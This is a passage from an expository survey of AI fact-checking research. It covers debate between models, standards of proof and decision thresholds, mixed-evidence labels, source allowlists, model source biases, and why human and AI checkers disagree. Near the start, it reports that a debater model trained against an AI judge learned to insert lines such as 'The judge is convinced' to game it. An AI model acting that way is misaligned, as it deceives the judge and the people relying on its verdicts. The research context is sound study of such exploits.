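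Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This difference may be due to the difficulty of the stories rather than speaking order, because each story had a fixed order and the true side may have spoken first in the two easier ones.

Adding an opponent during training can give the judge some protection from being exploited. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using a model as the judge. A model trained to argue without an opponent began to insert comments such as "The judge is convinced". With a deliberately weakened judge, adding a critic kept the verdicts more accurate. Letting the first model answer the critic helped further, but that answer made no difference with the normal judge. Carro and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues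 in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

### Debaters who share a mistake

Debate also fails when both debaters believe the same falsehood. Suppose two copies of a model both learned the outdated press figure for the rise in San Francisco's rents. If one uses the figure, the other has no reason to challenge it, and the judge may take the silence as agreement. More training doesn't solve this, because neither copy can win by pointing out a mistake it does not recognise. The experiments force debaters to disagree about the final answer, but not about every claim along the way.

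Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10 percent of the time. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models at deciding whether answers were correct. The best jury of three scored 89.61 percent, barely above the best single judge's 89.55, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. When the models debated one another, they never did better than the strongest member working alone.

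Using models from different developers may help, though they are often trained on much of the same text. It is more reliable to give one debater evidence that the other lacks, such as the economists' slides with the later estimate.

### From two assigned answers to an open-ended dispute

In these experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which the researchers know to be true. Carro and colleagues chose their subjects partly because politically divisive questions often have no agreed answer to measure accuracy against. Rahman and colleagues studied a controversial subject, but each claim had an expert label. The results therefore apply best to single factual claims within a dispute, such as how much San Francisco's rental supply fell.

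Debate can also expose omissions that claim-by-claim checking misses. If one side lists only the harms of rent control, the other has a reason to mention the tenants who were able to stay in their homes, and can do so without an answer key.

Someone still has to choose the two answers. If the choice is between "rent control makes cities less affordable" and "rent control does not make cities less affordable", neither side has a reason to argue that rent control lowers rents for some people and raises them for others. DebateCV's four verdicts allow for mixed evidence, but its debaters still argue only for and against the claim as written. Letting the debaters propose their own answers would help, but both answers might then be wrong.

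An open-ended dispute also has no single text that both sides must quote from. A verified quotation from a hidden story shows what is in the story, but in a dispute about rent control, each side can accurately quote a different study. The judge then has to decide which study to trust, and most of these experiments don't test that.

Narrowing a debate to a single checkable claim works when the answer depends on that claim, but a political conclusion usually depends on several claims. A judge who watched model A lose the argument over the 15 percent figure might conclude that rent control does not reduce supply, even though model B said that supply fell by 6 to 7 percent.

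## How much evidence is enough

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before someone accepts a claim for a given purpose. It is separate from the burden of proof, which determines who has to supply the evidence. The same evidence can meet one standard and fail another. In Diamond and colleagues' slides, for example, the estimated fall in renters is 14.5 percent, with a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, which gives a p-value of about 0.053. A researcher who calls results significant below 0.1 would accept that the number of renters fell, but one who uses the usual limit of 0.05 would not.

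### Standards in law and in Carneades

Courts in the United States require stronger proof when a mistake would be worse. In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. Some more serious civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, require clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Judges rarely put a percentage on the two higher standards.

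Carneades, a computer model of argument, turns these standards into tests that a program can apply. Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Douglas Walton introduced it in 2007, and Gordon and Walton later added versions of the legal standards. Each argument for or against a claim gets a weight from 0 to 1, and the program compares the strongest argument on each side. The table shows this for the claim that San Francisco's 1994 law raised rents across the city, with invented weights of 0.7 for the argument that a smaller supply raised rents and 0.4 for the objection that technology jobs raised them instead.

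| Standard | What the claim needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one argument in its favour | Passes |
| Preponderance | A stronger argument for it than against it | Passes |
| Clear and convincing | Also a minimum weight (say 0.6) and a minimum lead (say 0.4) | Fails, because the lead is 0.3 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Also no opposing argument above a low ceiling (say 0.2) | Fails |

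Someone still has to choose the weights, the minimum, the lead and the ceiling. Because only the strongest argument on each side counts, repeating a weak argument ten times adds nothing. But five independent studies also count for no more than the best of them, although together they should be more convincing.

### The threshold rule

If the checker can estimate a claim's probability and the costs of a mistake, the standard follows by arithmetic. Let p be the probability that the claim is true. Accepting it costs A if it is false, rejecting it costs R if it is true, and a right decision costs nothing. "Rejecting" here means declining to accept the claim, not declaring it false. Then:

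expected cost of accepting = (1 − p) × A

expected cost of rejecting = p × R

Accepting is cheaper when (1 − p)A is less than pR. Adding pA to both sides gives A < p(A + R), so the rule is to accept the claim when:

p > A / (A + R)

Suppose a newspaper is deciding whether to print that the 1994 law raised rents across San Francisco. Its editor thinks printing a false claim would be four times as bad as leaving out a true one, so A is 4, R is 1 and the threshold is 0.8. If the claim has a 60 percent chance of being true, the editor should leave it out, because printing it has an expected loss of 1.6 and leaving it out has an expected loss of 0.6.

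Suppose an economist is deciding whether the same claim deserves a study. Missing a real effect would be four times as bad as investigating a false lead, the reverse of the editor's situation, so the threshold is 0.2. The expected loss is 0.4 from going ahead and 2.4 from dropping the idea. The economist should therefore go ahead, even though the same evidence was too weak for the editor.

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the civil standard of proof. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If his maxim means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

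Many checkers can also answer "not enough evidence", which adds a second threshold. Suppose a wrong "supported" or "refuted" carries a penalty of 4, and "not enough evidence" always carries a penalty of 1 because it leaves the reader without an answer. "Supported" then has the lowest expected penalty when p is above 0.75, "refuted" when p is below 0.25, and "not enough evidence" in between. If the penalty for a wrong verdict is 10 instead, the thresholds move to 0.9 and 0.1. A checker that leaves many claims undecided may therefore have poor evidence, or its designers may worry a lot about mistakes.

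### Is the threshold a value judgement?

The costs in the rule are judgements about what matters, and people can disagree about them even if they agree on every fact. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists therefore cannot keep ethics out of their work:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
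3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter.

Richard Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. People would rightly want more evidence for the claim about the drug. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. It also applies to programs that check claims, since a program that prints "supported" has a threshold of evidence, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

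Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, but concluded that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The evidence that it is safe could be good enough for a vet to use it on pet monkeys but not for a doctor to use it on children. A single verdict cannot suit both, because a threshold strict enough for the doctor would needlessly stop the vet. A checker of political claims has the same difficulty, because its reader could be an editor, an economist or a tenant.

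Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.8. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that the objection was serious. He also conceded that his proposal looks little like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without probabilities. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2022) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, using a more general assumption about the form their reports take.

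Isaac Levi objected instead that Rudner confused believing a claim with acting on it. On Levi's view, only decisions about action need ethical values. The distinction matters for the economist with a threshold of 0.2, who can reasonably study a claim she thinks is probably false. But a published verdict doesn't separate belief from action, because readers will use it to decide both what to believe and what to do.

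Jeffrey's advice works best where people can test the probabilities, as they can with weather forecasts. Nobody has a tested way to assign a probability to the claim that rent control raised rents across a city, and a figure like "73 percent" could look more precise than it is. A checker that has to use labels can at least state roughly how sure it must be before it labels a claim "supported", so that readers with more to lose from an error can ask for more evidence.

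### What to call mixed evidence

A checker whose only labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence" has no good label for a claim with strong evidence on both sides. "Not enough evidence" would suggest that more searching might help, even though the checker may already have found a great deal of evidence.

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", to a collection of 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. The label covers both claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context. Two good studies of rent control can disagree without anyone misleading the audience, whereas a speaker who quotes only the harms from Diamond and colleagues' slides misleads the audience even though the source is consistent. A reader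 who sees only the shared label can't tell whether to doubt the research or the speaker.

*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) labels some of its 1,535 claims about the climate "disputed". For each claim, a program retrieved five sentences from Wikipedia, and annotators decided whether each sentence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. One supporting sentence was enough to label a claim "supports", and one refuting sentence was enough for "refutes", but a claim with both kinds was labelled "disputed".

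| Verdict | AVeriTeC test set (%) | Climate-FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 25.5 | 42.7 |
| Refuted | 62.0 | 16.5 |
| Not enough evidence | 6.2 | 30.9 |
| Conflicting, cherry-picked or disputed | 6.3 | 10.0 |

These shares partly reflect how the researchers chose the claims. Journalists tend to investigate claims that look false, which explains why most claims in AVeriTeC are refuted.

Climate-FEVER labels a claim "disputed" when annotators mark some evidence sentences as supporting it and others as refuting it, which can happen even when climate scientists agree. Two sentences may address different parts of a long claim, or an annotator may misread one. If a true claim has five supporting sentences and annotators wrongly mark each one as refuting 5 percent of the time, independently, the claim has a 23 percent chance of being wrongly labeled "disputed" (1 − 0.95⁵). Misreadings were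 probably common, because the annotators' agreement was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect.

The checker in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of conflicting evidence. It reports a conflict only if sources both support and refute part of the claim and nothing resolves the disagreement. It must then cite both sides. The 7 percent and 5 percent figures for the rise in San Francisco's rents would probably not count as a conflict, because the later slides replaced the figure in the early press reports.

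Researchers often leave mixed claims out of their tests. Diggelmann and colleagues excluded the disputed claims when they tested their own checker, and *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) also excluded them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded any claim on which two successive pairs of annotators failed to agree. Scores from such tests give little indication of how a checker would handle the claims that people argue about most.

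### Why "not found" does not mean "false"

A search that finds no support for a claim may be evidence against it. That evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find support if the claim were true. Suppose a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true before anyone searches, and a search never finds support for a false claim. If the search would find support for a true claim 90 percent of the time, an empty result lowers the probability to 9 percent (0.05 / 0.55). If it would find support 20 percent of the time, an empty result lowers the probability only to 44 percent (0.40 / 0.90).

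A search that finds nothing is good evidence against the claim that a state abolished rent control last year, since newspapers and official records would mention it. It is poor evidence against the claim that a landlord privately paid a tenant to leave. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) found that programs had particular trouble confirming that an event had not happened if few people would have reported it. The programs also struggled with search forms and long PDFs, so they could miss publicly available facts.

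Several popular tools merge "not found" with "false". FActScore and SAFE's F1 at K count only supported claims, so an undecided claim lowers the score as much as a refuted one. VeriScore labels both "unsupported". In VeriScore's human check, more than nine in ten of the claims without support were undecided, so a reader who took "unsupported" to mean "false" would usually go beyond the evidence. Merging the two makes sense if the score measures how much of an answer has support, but not if someone presents the rest as the model's error rate.

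The tools can also be too lenient. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConflictScore* that FActScore treats all its documents as one source, so a claim can count as supported if any document supports it, even if others contradict it. This is in effect the scintilla standard. Liu and colleagues instead compare each claim with each document and report the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. In one of their examples, FActScore would give an answer a perfect score because all six of its claims have some support, but four of them also have a document that contradicts them.

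Their measure gives a claim that every document contradicts the same good score as one that every document supports, because a claim counts as conflicted only when documents disagree about it. The measure also counts documents without judging their quality, so one carelessly written web page can make a well-established claim look contentious.

### JSFactCheckBench

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, argue that a checker's score depends on which claims it checks, the date and importance attached to each claim, and which sources it may use. Their Japanese test collection, JSFactCheckBench, specifies all of these. They built it in five steps:

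1. They took 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models.
2. A program split the 170 answers into claims, leaving 1,913 after the researchers removed duplicates and unclear ones.
3. A search program looked for evidence on each claim and kept up to ten pages from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains.
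4. Three professional annotators judged each claim as of a reference time. This was the day the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim specified another time.
5. The annotators also marked each claim as main if it directly answered the question, supplementary if it added related information, or irrelevant.

The reference time matters because the answers to 46 percent of the questions can change, for example when a company alters a product. A claim's importance matters because "Calling an ambulance is free" answers the question, while "The hospital may charge for treatment" does not.

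| Label | Main | Supplementary | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 | 929 (48.6%) |
| Refuted | 70 | 172 | 8 | 250 (13.1%) |
| Not enough evidence | 140 | 345 | 74 | 559 (29.2%) |
| Cannot be true or false | 23 | 108 | 44 | 175 (9.1%) |
| Total | 483 | 1,250 | 180 | 1,913 |

In both the main and the supplementary groups, about 22 percent of the claims that the annotators could settle were wrong, so the errors were not confined to minor details. The models that wrote the answers are now old, and newer ones may do better.

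For the 29.2 percent of claims without enough evidence, the searches found pages on the right subject, but the pages did not settle the claim. Only 2 of the 1,913 claims had no page to read, and the average claim had 9.4. The researchers left out paywalled pages and PDF files, which often contain official statistics, so evidence that would settle some of these claims may still exist.

Each annotator spent about three minutes per claim. With three annotators, checking a claim cost about $7.50, and checking an average answer cost roughly $85. These costs cover only reading and judging, since software had already found the pages.

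Niwa and colleagues then tested six models as checkers: four small open models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. All six were less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, though the gap was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6 percent, but its accuracy on main claims was 67.0 percent, below GPT-5.1's 70.7 percent. A single overall score would have hidden these differences because supplementary claims are far more numerous.

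Finding the right passage was harder for the models than reading it. Their macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.77 when they received the passage that the annotators had used, and from 0.46 to 0.71 when they had to find it among up to ten pages. Stating the reference time changed only some models' scores, by up to 0.06.

Adding the user's question and the model's full answer sharply lowered the scores of the four open models. Given the passage, one of them, LLM-jp-4, went from labelling 54 percent of claims "supported" to labelling 93 percent that way, although its instructions were to judge only the claim. A checker sometimes needs the whole conversation to understand a claim, but a weak checker may then treat a fluent answer as evidence that the claim is true.

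### When one verdict outranks another

When one of the three annotators chose "supported" or "refuted" and the other two chose "not enough evidence", Niwa and colleagues kept the single annotator's verdict because it came with evidence. They used a majority vote only when some annotators chose "supported" and others chose "refuted".

This rule makes sense when the annotators differ because one of them found evidence the others missed. If two people miss a paragraph that says ambulances are free and the third quotes it, the third is right. The rule goes wrong when all three have read the same paragraph and disagree about whether it is enough. Suppose the claim is that rent control cut San Francisco's rental supply by 15 percent. One annotator reads the abstract of Diamond and colleagues' study and chooses "supported". The other two notice that the figure covers only small, older buildings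 and choose "not enough evidence". The rule discards their verdict even though it rests on a closer reading.

The table shows the trade-off for invented error rates, assuming that the annotators work independently.

| Situation | Chance for each annotator | If one of three is enough | If two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page settles the claim, and the annotator sees this | 60% | Right 94% of the time | Right 65% of the time |
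| No page settles the claim, but the annotator thinks one does | 10% | Wrong 27% of the time | Wrong 3% of the time |

A better procedure would show the quoted passage to the two annotators who had found nothing and ask them to judge again. In a similar check on a small scale, Niwa and colleagues had two other people relabel 50 claims using the passages from the original judgments. Both agreed with the original label on 47. This suggests that the original annotators rarely misread passages, at least for these mostly simple claims.

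The rule is also weak for claims that something did not happen, such as "the weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April". If none of the pages mentioned such an announcement, the annotators chose "supported" and gave no link. That is reasonable for a public agency whose announcements are easy to find, but it treats "not found" as proof that the event did not occur. The paper describes no exception for these verdicts, so they would also outrank "not enough evidence", even without any quoted evidence.

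### Which sources count

An allowlist is a list of sources that a checker may use, drawn up before anyone looks at the claims. A blocklist bans certain sources and admits all others, including ones nobody has examined. The allowlist for JSFactCheckBench admits government, university and registered company domains, the members of Japan's newspaper association, companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and sites that Japanese Wikipedia cites repeatedly in articles on subjects such as politics and disasters. Niwa and colleagues excluded blogs because it is often unclear who is responsible for them. They also excluded two fact-checking sites, which might have given away the verdict.

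A test described by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center shows why that last exclusion matters. Researchers asked 15 models to predict the ratings that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. When they supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best macro-F1 score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The researchers conclude that models mainly lack the right information. But PolitiFact had also assigned the ratings, so the result shows that models can use an existing fact-check without establishing that they could check a new claim with good sources.

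Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources they have often argued about, with ratings from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means editors should normally avoid the source. The ratings summarise past discussions, and a source's rating can differ by subject or change after a new discussion. In 2017, for example, editors decided to stop using the *Daily Mail* in most cases.

Critics object that such lists build in a viewpoint. The people who compile a list decide what makes a source trustworthy, and institutions with money and official status tend to qualify. The objection is strongest when an institution on the list is a party to the dispute. Twelve of the 85 questions in JSFactCheckBench concern nuclear energy, and its list admits ministries and power companies but not an independent scientist's blog. In the rent-control dispute, a similar list would admit Diamond and colleagues'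 study but might exclude Preston and Singh's pamphlet, which correctly pointed out that the rise in citywide rents was an inference.

Defenders of a published source list can reply that every checker selects its sources somehow. Without a list, the sources depend on a search engine's ranking, which outsiders cannot inspect. With a published list, critics can add a source they think is missing and see which verdicts change. If none do, the list's viewpoint did not matter for those claims.

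This reply justifies publishing the list, but it doesn't show that any particular list is fair, and it won't satisfy someone who rejects the standards behind the list. The list would work better if it were used for testimony and not for arguments. A reader who can't verify a figure has to trust whoever reports it, so the source's record matters. But anyone can assess Preston and Singh's point by reading the study, no matter who makes the point. Ratings should also depend on the subject. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines, although newspapers usually rank above individuals.

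### What models find convincing

Researchers have tried to find out what standard a model applies when its sources disagree. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, along with web passages arguing for each answer. They gave models one passage from each side and recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with.

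Relevance to the question mattered most. A passage won more often when the researchers added a line saying it was about the question. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone made no difference or reduced its chances. These results, all from models that are now old, do not prove that the models judged the passages poorly. A language model had added the references, so a careful reader might not have trusted the passage more either. The researchers also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models often lacked information about who had written a passage or when.

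Schuster and colleagues tested how sources affect which of two conflicting claims a model prefers, using 13 open-weight models. They took fictional people, buildings and organisations from the NeoQA dataset so that the models could not already know the answers. They altered the details to make pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact, then attributed the tables to different invented sources. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and social media accounts with more followers.

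Repetition could reverse this order. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, all 13 models favoured the repeated version, although no new source had confirmed it. Listing two users above a single copy of the table had much less effect, so the models reacted more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough. Training one small model further and telling it to consider credibility reduced the effect by up to 79 percent.

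Many web pages copy the same report. A model that retrieves four articles with the old 7 percent figure for San Francisco's rents, and one set of slides with the later 5 percent figure, might output 7 percent. A checker can reduce this risk by tracing the articles to their common origin and counting them as one source.

Other tests suggest that models often rely on rough cues. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models followed more recent evidence more consistently than evidence described as more reliable. Recency would help with the San Francisco figures only if no later article had repeated the old figure. Models may also reach a verdict before they see any evidence. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), most of the seven models tested were already highly confident about more than 80 percent of the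 claims at that stage.

Asking models for a balanced answer doesn't reliably help. Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contentious questions. Just over half of the claims in the answers were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. The strongest request for balance lowered that share by about 1 percentage point for GPT-5.4 Mini and raised it by 2 points for Qwen3-32B.

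Schuster and colleagues also let the models say that a question could not be answered. This was the right answer when the two tables named no source, because nothing in them favoured either version. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 percent, and only one gave it more than 50 percent. A developer who builds a checker on such a model therefore can't rely on it to withhold a verdict. The developer needs to set a threshold for "not enough evidence" and test whether the checker keeps to it.

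## What to do when checkers disagree

Two checkers can give the same claim different verdicts because one of them made a mistake, because they read the claim differently, or because they require different amounts of evidence. Asking a third checker helps with mistakes but does little about the other two causes.

### Error, ambiguity and standards

Suppose one checker labels the claim "Rent control in San Francisco cut the rental supply by 15 percent" as supported, and another does not. The table shows how each cause could produce this disagreement.

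| Cause | How it could arise here | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Both take the claim to be about the whole city, but one overlooks that the study's 15 percent covers only small, older buildings | Show each checker the other's evidence and have both judge again |
| Ambiguity | One takes "the rental supply" to mean the newly covered buildings, and the other takes it to mean the whole city | Rewrite the claim as two claims and give each its own verdict |
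| Standards | Both apply the claim to the covered buildings and know that the p-value is about 0.053, but one accepts results below 0.1 and the other only those below 0.05 | Publish the standard beside each verdict |

To find out why checkers disagree, one can ask each of them to restate the claim, quote the evidence it used and say how strong the evidence has to be. If the restatements differ, the claim is ambiguous. If they match but the checkers quote different passages, or read the same passage differently, at least one checker has probably made an error. If only the required strength differs, the checkers have different standards.

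A majority vote works best when checkers disagree because some of them made mistakes, provided that they make mistakes independently. When they interpret an ambiguous claim differently or apply different standards of evidence, a vote only shows which interpretation or standard is more common. An editor who needs strong evidence has no reason to adopt the standard of an economist looking for something to study.

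### Do professional fact-checkers agree?

The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler, in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), criticized professional fact-checkers for giving a single rating to statements containing several facts, rating predictions, and having no systematic way of choosing which statements to check. They thought these practices reflected an assumption that facts are unambiguous, so that a politician who disputes them must be wrong or lying.

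Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had drawn many examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly, and had generalised too far from them. She also compared verdicts on political advertisements and found that fact-checkers were highly consistent. This consistency counters the charge that ratings are arbitrary, but not the charge about compound statements and predictions, because several organisations could handle those badly in the same way.

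Later comparisons seem to contradict one another. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. According to Lee and colleagues' *Matching claims appendix*, she used 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 *Post* articles from the 2016 presidential race. Only about one statement in ten had been checked by both organisations. They mostly agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, and agreed less in the middle of the scale.

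An abstract of Lim's draft, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) reprints, gives the agreement as a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and calls this much too low for social science. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of claims on which two checkers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two fact-checkers each rate 80 percent of claims false and 20 percent true. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 85 percent, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.53. Two checkers can therefore agree on most claims and still have a kappa near Lim's.

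The largest of these comparisons, *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), covers 22,349 articles published between 2016 and August 2022 by PolitiFact and Snopes, a site known for checking rumours. The researchers used software to match claims about the same information, and found a PolitiFact match for 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of these, or 69.6 percent. The researchers read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

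| Reason | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rating scales do not line up | 98 | Snopes has labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" |
| The organisations focused on different things | 59 | Both found that members of Congress had not received a 21 percent pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because their office budgets had grown |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 | Snopes checked whether five people died in the Capitol riot, and PolitiFact checked whether only one did |
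| Other reasons, mainly timing | 14 | Includes the only real contradiction |

Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high, since only one case in 749 was a real contradiction. The table supports them in that errors explain very few of the differences. But the researchers decided what counted as a contradiction after seeing the verdicts, and some of the 59 differences in focus could also be differences in standards. Comparing only the labels shows more conflict, since they differed for 193 of the 749 claims even after the researchers merged "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False".

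The choice of claims probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. A rumour about a photograph usually has a definite answer, whereas candidates often choose words that can be read in several ways. Lee and colleagues also describe a 2015 study by Morgan Marietta and others, in which three fact-checking organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt. Claims in open-ended disputes are likely to be more like those about the debt.

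Ratings create some disagreement. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, describes choosing one as "an editorial, not a scientific, method". Two editors who agree on every fact about the pay rise can still disagree about whether a growing office budget makes the claim slightly true. Readers who want to know whether fact-checkers disagree about the facts should therefore compare their articles before their ratings.

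### The same model, asked again

A model can also give conflicting answers to the same question. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each was true or false. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. In a Washington State University news release quoted by HealthDay (2026), Cicek said that some hypotheses got five "true" answers and five "false" ones.

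| Ten answers to one hypothesis | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Mixed | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| All wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The newer model was more consistent, but the share of hypotheses that it got wrong every time did not fall. When GPT-5 mini gave the same answer ten times, it was right in 84 percent of cases (72.9 / 86.8), compared with 80 percent overall. When its answers varied, they were right little more than half the time. Repeating the question therefore identifies claims on which the model is nearly guessing, but a unanimous answer is only slightly more likely to be right than a single one.

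The 80 percent is also less impressive than it looks. GPT-5 mini usually answered "true", so it was right about only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the original studies had failed to confirm. For it to reach 80 percent overall, the studies must have confirmed at least 76 percent of the hypotheses, which means a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76 percent. Some of the model's answers may also have been wrongly marked as errors, because the answer key was the journals' results and a study can miss a real effect.

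A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. The Russian news article *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026) reports that researchers from University College London and UNESCO tested 33 models on climate questions in English and 12 other languages, and that nearly half of the questions got different answers from the same model depending on the language. Two people who check a claim with the same chatbot in different languages could therefore each get a verdict that supports their own side.

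### Full Fact's two tests

Errors on breaking news are harder to measure because the facts and the available evidence keep changing. From February 2026, Full Fact reporters put questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, all through developers' channels. They asked just before publishing a fact-check and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not publish the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

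The models often disagreed about the same picture. When shown an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Grok called it real, ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the back of a bus. A majority vote would not have helped, since all three were wrong.

Publishing the fact-check corrected many of the models' answers, but six of the 39 errors occurred after publication, and five of those repeated an earlier mistake. Grok withdrew a quotation falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani after Full Fact debunked it, but then denied that he was mayor of New York. Corrected answers often cited Full Fact's own article, so their agreement with Full Fact is not independent confirmation.

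Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a more systematic test, in which staff asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the test began in mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news summary. The answers were accurate on many questions, but some changed from day to day. Several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days, but wrongly dated it to 2022 on others.

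Some of the mistakes in this test were easy to trace. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who had crossed to the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. It had subtracted July's 2,316 from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so the result still included the arrivals of 1 August. Anyone who saw the subtraction could correct it. Other answers failed because of ambiguity. Where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models gave one part's rule as if it covered the whole country. The claim should state the place, because asking again the next day would not resolve the ambiguity.

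Organisations that audit chatbots also report very different error rates. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that an October audit for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent of answers about the American midterms. In May, Forum AI had found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of election answers, according to The Straits Times. The two audits used different questions, chatbots and graders. Forum AI's audit included Grok, which had the highest error rate, at nearly 52 percent. However, if each chatbot answered the same number of questions, leaving Grok out would lower the average only to about 31 percent.

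Different standards probably explain part of the rest of the gap. In the audit that NPR describes, the figure rises from 5.1 to 10.9 percent if misleading claims are counted as well as clear errors. Nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the chatbots until both auditors grade the same set of answers.

### How Audit-then-Score works

Researchers usually test checkers against labels that experts wrote once and nobody revised. If a checker disagrees with the label, it loses a point, even when the label is wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, propose a procedure called Audit-then-Score, which lets the checker dispute the label first. Each claim in their test collection has a label and a rationale, meaning a written justification with evidence. The procedure then runs as follows:

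1. A checker, called the challenger, gives a verdict on every claim.
2. Wherever its verdict differs from the current label, it submits a proposed label and a rationale.
3. An auditor, who may be an expert or another program, compares this rationale with the existing one and accepts the proposal if its evidence or reasoning is better.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the collection.
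5. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

Suppose the collection labels the claim "Rent control cut San Francisco's rental supply by 15 percent" as supported and quotes the abstract of a paper by Diamond and colleagues. A challenger proposes "contradictory" and cites their slides, which put the citywide fall at 6 percent. The auditor sees that the abstract's figure covers only some buildings and changes the label. Under the usual method, the challenger would have lost a point despite reading the evidence more carefully.

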